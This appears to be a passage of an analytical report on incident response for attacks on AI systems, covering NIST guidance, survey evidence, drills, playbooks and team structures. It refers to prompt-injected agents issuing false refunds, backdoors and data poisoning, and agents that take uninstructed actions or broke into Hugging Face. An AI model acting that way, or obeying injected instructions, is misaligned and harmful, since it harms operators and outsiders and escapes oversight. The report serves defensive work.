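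A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It should help responders name attacks consistently, and NIST intends it to inform future practice guides, but it does not cover how to respond when an attack succeeds. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published the promised update.

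Industry has not settled on a method either. At the May workshop, CrowdStrike presented a framework for investigating attacks on AI systems, from hosted language models to servers that a company runs itself. The framework was still a draft, according to the abstract published by NIST (2026).

The government has moved faster on agents that misbehave without an attacker. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. According to a footnote, an agent that obeys a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor is acting on instructions, so neither counts as the primary cause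 of a control incident. The definition therefore excludes the attacks on the invoice agent and the retailer's agent, along with most other attacks on AI.

Some of the practices would also help against attackers. Developers should give agents as little access as possible, build ways to stop them quickly, and run drills. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their environment.

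Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". According to CPO Magazine's *Ariel Parnes*, he is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga. The company helps organisations prepare for and respond to cloud attacks, so it could gain customers from guidance aimed at victims. He still has a point. The guidance tells developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them. But when agents broke into Hugging Face, the company did not know whose agents they were, so it would not have known which developer's channel to use. It needed advice on what to do in the meantime, and the guidance is not primarily for companies in its position.

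### How many organisations are ready

Reliable figures on how many organisations have an AI response plan, or have tested one, are hard to find, and the figures that circulate tend to measure something else. For example, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP's guide cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. An organisation could be doing that work, perhaps by filtering prompts, without a plan for what to do if the filter fails, or it could have a good general response plan and still tell the survey that it wasn't working on those risks.

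The other evidence is testimony. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, but does not give a number. Gekker and colleagues describe current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Saul reports missing logs at Amazon Web Services, which also suggests poor preparation. However, his customers are companies that have called for help, and better-prepared companies may call less often.

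Many organisations also lack a general incident response process that they could extend to AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized Japanese companies, which found that few had set up response systems and procedures for security incidents of any kind. Companies without them need basics such as a contact list and tested backups before they need a playbook for poisoned embeddings.

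A better survey would ask separately whether a company has an incident response plan, whether the plan mentions AI, and whether the company has rehearsed it recently. Of 100 hypothetical companies that use AI agents, 60 might have a plan, 25 of those plans might mention AI, and eight of those 25 companies might have rehearsed theirs in the past year. The survey's sponsor could then truthfully report that 60% have a response plan or that 92% have not rehearsed one for AI in the past year. A sponsor that sells response services would have a reason to prefer the second figure.

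Self-reported answers are also weak evidence of what a company can do. A security chief may believe that the company logs every document its agents retrieve, while the engineers know that the logging stopped after an update. It would be more useful to ask whether the company has ever tried to find every conversation that used a particular document, and how long the most recent attempt took.

### What exercises can show

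In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined incident without touching the real systems. The JCDC playbook draws on two such exercises, which CISA's partners held in 2024 with participants from government and industry. Joint exercises can reveal problems that no company would discover alone, such as two organisations each expecting the other to warn a supplier.

In-Q-Tel's exercise is smaller, a 60-minute role-play of a crisis involving a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario has no attacker, but participants must decide whether to keep using a system they no longer trust when they have nothing better, a decision that also arises in attacks.

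The retailer could run a similar session. The organiser describes a scenario in which a clerk finds 30 refunds without photographs on a Saturday evening, and asks who can remove the agent's refund tool. If everyone names the same engineer, the organiser says she is on a plane. An hour-long session can reveal missing deputies, outdated telephone numbers and disagreements about who may shut down a profitable service. These problems are easy to fix, and they would delay the response to any kind of attack.

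Talking through an incident cannot show whether the technology works. Participants may say "we search the retrieval log" even if the log lasts only 24 hours or nobody has permission to read it. CoSAI therefore also recommends technical drills, where staff analyse logs, test containment and recovery, and time each step. It also suggests simulated attacks and exercises with business staff.

The organisers of a drill know which conversations were affected, so they can calculate what share the responders missed, which nobody could do in a real incident. The retailer could plant a harmless marked article in a copy of its index, run 10,000 test conversations through the agent, and record which ones retrieved the article. If 30 conversations retrieved it and the responders found 24 of them, they missed a fifth. The team could also time how long it takes to revoke the payment key, and confirm that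 refunds stop.

Drill results still need careful interpretation, because people who know that a drill is coming will be more alert than usual, and organisers tend to choose attacks they understand. A team that handles prompt injection well may know nothing about a backdoor in a rented model. CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, each with a different type of scenario. At that rate, a company would need a year and a half to cover CoSAI's six sample playbooks once, and by then it might be using different models.

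### The missing validated playbooks

Gekker and colleagues asked their experts to rank priorities for AI security. Response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared collection of security resources and specifications for testing by simulated attackers, but did not reach the top ten for importance. The experts apparently saw playbooks as a cheap improvement but considered other work, such as deterring hostile states and sharing information about incidents, more important. The authors' disclosed commercial interests include testing, auditing and standards, but not playbooks.

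The paper calls for comprehensive playbooks that have been validated in operation, suit different roles in the AI supply chain, and are used across the field. The published guides fall short mainly on validation and adoption. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that many efforts already exist, and advise anyone planning another to review them first. Carefully testing the existing general frameworks would probably add more than writing a fifth.

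Playbooks need to differ by role because companies control different parts of a system. If someone poisons a model through its fine-tuning data, the provider has to decide whether to stop all fine-tuning, withdraw access or return to an earlier version. A retailer that rents the model can only disable its agent, switch to another model or press the provider for updates. Their playbooks should include agreed steps for sharing information, such as who tells whom that the earlier version is safe. CoSAI's sample playbooks do not include such steps, and the only alert in the prompt injection playbook goes to the company's own security staff.

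Gekker and colleagues recommend testing playbooks in studies and exercises before the field adopts them widely. A trial could give several teams the same simulated attack, some with a playbook and some without, and compare how quickly they stop the harm, how many affected conversations they find and whether they destroy evidence. The trial could show that a playbook makes things worse. For example, a team that follows the prompt injection sample exactly might close the case after the log entry, while a team without a playbook might keep looking for more false refunds.

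Even good results could go out of date, because the retailer's playbook depends on details of its agent, such as which key controls refunds and where the notes are stored. An update can change these without anyone thinking of the playbook. The simplest protection is to include a short drill in each major update, so that the people who changed the system find out at once whether they can still stop it.

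## Whether AI needs response teams of its own

A playbook is only useful if somebody can carry it out. The argument for giving AI dedicated response teams has four premises:

1. Attacks on AI systems are common enough, or harmful enough, to justify the cost.
2. Responding to them takes skills that ordinary responders lack.
3. An organisation has to bring those skills together before an incident.
4. Existing response teams will not acquire them soon enough.

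Even if all four are true, a company could hire AI specialists into its existing team. Anyone who wants a separate team must also show that it would work better than an enlarged one.

### How often attackers target AI systems

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents involve an attacker. Brennen cites an In-Q-Tel review of media reports in which only about eight of 169 incidents, or a twentieth, did, which seems to undermine the case for dedicated AI response teams. But if the media reported every failure and only one attack in ten, the true count would be about 80 attacks, or a third of all incidents.

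Surveys can uncover attacks that never reached the news. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three involved misleading inputs, though two of those were errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The other two involved training. In one, data labellers at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

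Of the other 19 people, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify. The participants were volunteers, some from an online community for software that tests models against attacks, so the survey can't show how often attacks happen. It does suggest that these people were at least as familiar with ordinary attacks as with attacks on models.

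*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers who can easily get what they want have little reason to use the elaborate methods in academic papers. It draws on a review of recent research and three case studies with large companies. One case study looked at 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection, and another looked at entries in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients.

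Pustozerova and colleagues cite a second study for the claim that attackers prefer cheaper methods, but that study did not examine attackers' choices. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about which parts of their AI systems outsiders could access. About a third let outsiders query their model and see the answers, and a quarter gave them no access. Only 4.7% allowed access to both training data and inputs, which a typical backdoor attack needs. The researchers suggest that this limited access may help explain why so few incidents are known.

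That explanation is less reassuring now. Most of the poisoning studies the researchers compared with practice altered 10% to 30% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually reach. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor using 250 poisoned documents. Almost half the practitioners fine-tuned models from other suppliers, so an attacker could poison those models before the practitioners received them. The researchers also did not invite people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, although many companies now build their agents on rented models.

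### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recorded AI incidents have grown quickly in number. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts by the Stanford AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts include every kind of harm. If 5% of the 2025 incidents involved an attacker, the share in In-Q-Tel's review, about 18 were attacks. By comparison, Verizon's 2026 report on ordinary security covers more than 31,000 incidents in 12 months, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

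The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because counts based on news reports miss a great deal. The same paper describes a search of the OECD's news-based monitor for cases where attackers used AI against large financial firms. The search found three clear matches in one year and four in the next, although malware made with the help of AI was common by 2026.

Other counts are too high. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that recorded 500 attacks on AI and another that documented 89 "real-world" scenarios, both drawing on MITRE's ATLAS. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS's case studies and found that academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, sometimes against real products. These cases show that an attack is possible, but they aren't evidence that criminals use it.

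In a presentation on the AI breaches of 2025, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP described attacks as "no longer just possibilities".

The best-documented intrusions often begin in familiar ways. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* describes an attack on 28 November 2025 that started with login credentials left in a publicly readable storage folder. The attacker gained full control of an Amazon cloud account in less than ten minutes, confirmed that nobody was logging the use of the account's AI models, and ran several of them, including Claude and DeepSeek R1. A cloud security team could have handled most of the response, though without logs of model use it would have struggled to find out what the attacker had asked the models to do.

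But attackers' preference for easy methods no longer protects AI systems, because prompt injection is easy. The attacker in the invoice case needed only one email. AI may also make the harder attacks easier. In a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. If models can also find vulnerabilities in other models, the 2023 findings may soon be out of date.

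Poor detection also hides attacks, especially model extraction and untriggered backdoors. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack. They discarded the answers, which were spread around the middle of the scale and uninformative.

The evidence on how often attacks happen is therefore too weak to justify a full-time team at most companies. For the developers of leading models, the possible harm is a better reason to have one. Gekker and colleagues note that a set of weights can represent billions of dollars of research, and the experts they interviewed consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. But a response team can do little once a thief has a copy of the weights, so its main value would be in noticing the theft while the files are still being transferred.

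### Three views of the discipline

An AI response team has less reason to be separate if it follows the same steps as every other response team. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, speakers from three companies took different positions on how far those steps apply to AI.

Saul, of Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued that responding to AI incidents is the same planning cycle with new assets, new people and new ways to fail, and not a new discipline. He says that better preparation, rather than more tools or bigger teams, distinguished the fastest responders among the AWS customers his team has helped. They had prepared better in three areas: the accounts that AI systems use, the logs they keep, and decisions about containment. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* likewise tells customers to follow the company's ordinary guide and consider some additional elements.

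US policy tends in the same direction. Raunak and Cihon quote the AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" and to response teams' equipment, such as the kits they carry to an incident.

Preparing, detecting, containing and recovering are such general steps that they would fit almost any emergency, which weakens Saul's position. Saul himself says that data poisoning, prompt injection and some other failures have no equivalent in traditional IT. He also gives no figures in his account of the fastest teams.

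Kyriakos Lambros works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He argues that existing plans don't cover AI, but that responders shouldn't start over. According to the abstract of his talk, published by NIST, the incident response life cycle still applies, but agents worsen one existing weakness in each phase until current plans stop working.

| Part of the response | What breaks, according to Lambros | An example from the earlier cases |
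|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning | The invoice agent's software and network traffic looked normal |
| Containment | Responders have to limit what an agent is authorised to do, instead of isolating part of a network | The retailer had to revoke the key that allowed refunds |
| Recovery | The team has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system, as well as a repair | The retailer would need to show why it considered the agent safe to restart |
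| Forensics | Investigators fail unless someone captured what they need to reproduce the incident | The manufacturer needed January's emails and memory entries in September |

The gaps in containment and forensics are the most convincing evidence that AI needs its own response teams, because the same problems arise in almost every case involving an agent. The gap in detection is less convincing, because a team that watches a model's written reasoning may see nothing wrong.

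Lambros does not name anyone who wants to rebuild incident response from scratch. James Perry, CrowdStrike's head of incident response, came closest at the workshop when he said that traditional methods "were not designed for" AI infrastructure. But Perry's draft framework offers a new method of investigation, which is much narrower than a new model of response.

A fuller case for a new model of incident response would start from three assumptions that Pustozerova and colleagues find in ordinary security: an attacker exploits a weakness, the operator suffers the harm, and a patch makes the system safer. An attack on an AI agent can break all three. The victim may be a stranger whose data the agent leaked, and a repair may only lower the chance that the same attack works again. Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, has proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from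 an attacker who adapts to them, so responders should expect some kinds of incident to recur.

These are good reasons to change what responders do in each phase, but not to replace the phases. Separate methods would also work badly for mixed attacks. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and uses it to poison training data, one team would investigate the password and another the model, and each might miss what the other knew. Lambros's position fits the evidence best, at least for agents. His employer profits from the idea that agents need special treatment, but AWS and CrowdStrike sell related services too, so none of the three speakers was neutral.

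### Skills, preparation and time

The most direct evidence that responders lack the necessary skills is old. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a machine learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and the security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks. One analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

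The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and responders have since gained guides, tools and some experience. The skills they need also depend on what their company does. A retailer that rents its model can't inspect the weights, so it needs people who can read an agent's logs, search an index and revoke a key. An experienced security analyst could probably learn to do this in weeks. A company that trains models also needs people who can trace poisoned data, look for a backdoor and judge whether retraining has worked.

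The engineers and data scientists who know a model's history usually work at the company already, but Saul notes that they may never have taken part in an incident response. He recommends including them in exercises. That would cost much less than hiring a new team.

The best-supported premise is the need to organise before an incident, because nobody can recover a log that was never kept. Containment also needs preparation, and Saul reports that customers who improvise it sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt other systems, and rolling back a model can break services that depend on it. He recommends writing down, for each part of an AI system, the ways to contain an attack, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Somebody has to be responsible for this work, but it doesn't require a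 permanent team.

Whether existing teams will learn fast enough probably depends on their size. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. The incident response businesses at AWS and CrowdStrike have since developed their own methods, so some existing teams can adapt. Small firms are the most likely to fall behind. But a firm that can't spare one person for training can't staff a dedicated team either, so its slow progress is a reason to share a team with other organisations.

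Bengio and colleagues write that prevention is not enough on its own, but that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, including misuse and malfunctions as well as attacks. This is another reason to be cautious about spending on response. A small company with one agent may gain more from limiting the agent's permissions than from paying for someone to respond when it goes wrong.

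### Four ways to organise the work

A company that decides it needs more expertise can get it in several ways. There appears to be no published comparison of how well they perform, so the table is based on how the work is divided in the cases above.

| | Standing AI unit | AI specialists inside the CSIRT | On-call group from several departments | Shared sector or national team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
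| Staffing | Five or six people to keep one on duty at all times | One to three specialists among ordinary responders | Named people from security, engineering, legal and the affected business, with deputies | Specialists whom members or a government pay for |
| Authority to shut down a model | Can hold it directly, within limits set by management | An extension of the CSIRT's existing powers | Needs written rules, because members answer to different managers | None; it can only advise the owner |
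| Access to the provider's logs | Direct if the company runs the model, otherwise by contract | By contract, through a known contact at the provider | By contract, if someone in the group knows what to ask for | Through the victim, or by agreement with providers |
| Best suited to | Model developers and large cloud providers | Large organisations with many AI systems | Medium-sized companies with a few important agents | Small organisations, and attacks that hit many victims |

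Round-the-clock cover makes a standing unit expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for holidays and illness. If a company suffers four serious attacks a year and each occupies three people for two weeks, the response takes 24 person-weeks, about a tenth of what a unit of five can do in a year. A model developer could use the remaining time to test its models and run drills, but a retailer would mostly be paying people to wait for attacks.

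Specialists inside the CSIRT spend that time on ordinary incidents, which keeps their general skills fresh and lets them see a mixed attack from the start. However, the company may depend on one specialist. If that person leaves or is on holiday, the CSIRT has no one with AI expertise, so at least one other responder should know how to read an agent's logs and disable its tools.

An on-call group costs little because its members already have other jobs. Kumar and colleagues found that the people who built models and the people who secured them could be in different teams, in the same team, or even the same person, depending on the organisation's size. An on-call group is most useful where builders and security staff are in different teams. Its main weakness is that it may lack the authority to act. If the engineer on call wants to stop an agent that earns money every minute, and the manager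 of that business refuses, the attack continues while they argue. The company should decide in advance how large a loss the engineer may cause without approval.

A shared team can gain experience that no small member could alone. A recruitment firm might face one poisoned hiring agent in ten years, while a team serving 500 such firms would see about 50 cases a year if that rate were typical. The team could also notice that several members had received the same poisoned file. But it can't switch off a member's agent, and it would often have to wait for the member to find someone to collect the evidence. Even the smallest member therefore needs one person who can stop the agent and save its logs.

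A sector body that passes on warnings does not necessarily provide this kind of help. The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing and incident response as separate activities, and a sharing center has no reason to keep investigators on call around the clock unless its members agree to pay for them. National teams are more likely to give small victims hands-on help, though CISA's recent loss of staff makes that doubtful in the United States.

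### Attacks and malfunctions in the first hours

The breakout sessions at NIST's workshop separated attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction, and NIST's planned guidance will do the same. A company that divided its responders this way would have to classify each incident before it knew the cause.

A combined team would also get more practice. Suppose a company has 40 AI incidents a year and attackers cause 5% of them. A team that handled only attacks would get two cases a year, and somebody else would have to pick them out from the other 38. Stopping an agent, saving its logs and finding the people affected are much the same whatever the cause, so a team that handled all 40 incidents would practise these steps almost every week.

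The later stages of a response depend on whether the incident was an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reports need more information about the attacker. A team that suspects an attack may want to keep quiet while it learns what the intruder can reach, but if a faulty model is giving patients the wrong dose, the hospital should warn them at once. A biased hiring model requires employment lawyers and statisticians, who would have little to do if a model's weights were stolen. A single team that employed all these people would be large and often idle.

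A sensible compromise is to have one place for reports and one group for the first response, then bring in different specialists when the cause becomes clearer. These specialists should stay in contact. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI needed both people who could recognise another company's stolen credentials and people who knew what its researchers had told the agents to do.

Until the cause is clear, the group should handle the evidence as if there had been an attack. When a chatbot recommends a fraudulent website, staff who assume it was a mistake, delete the false page and close the case may destroy the only record of who planted the page, and leave the attacker free to plant another. If the group investigates and finds that it was a mistake, the company has lost a few hours copying logs and checking who edited its documents.
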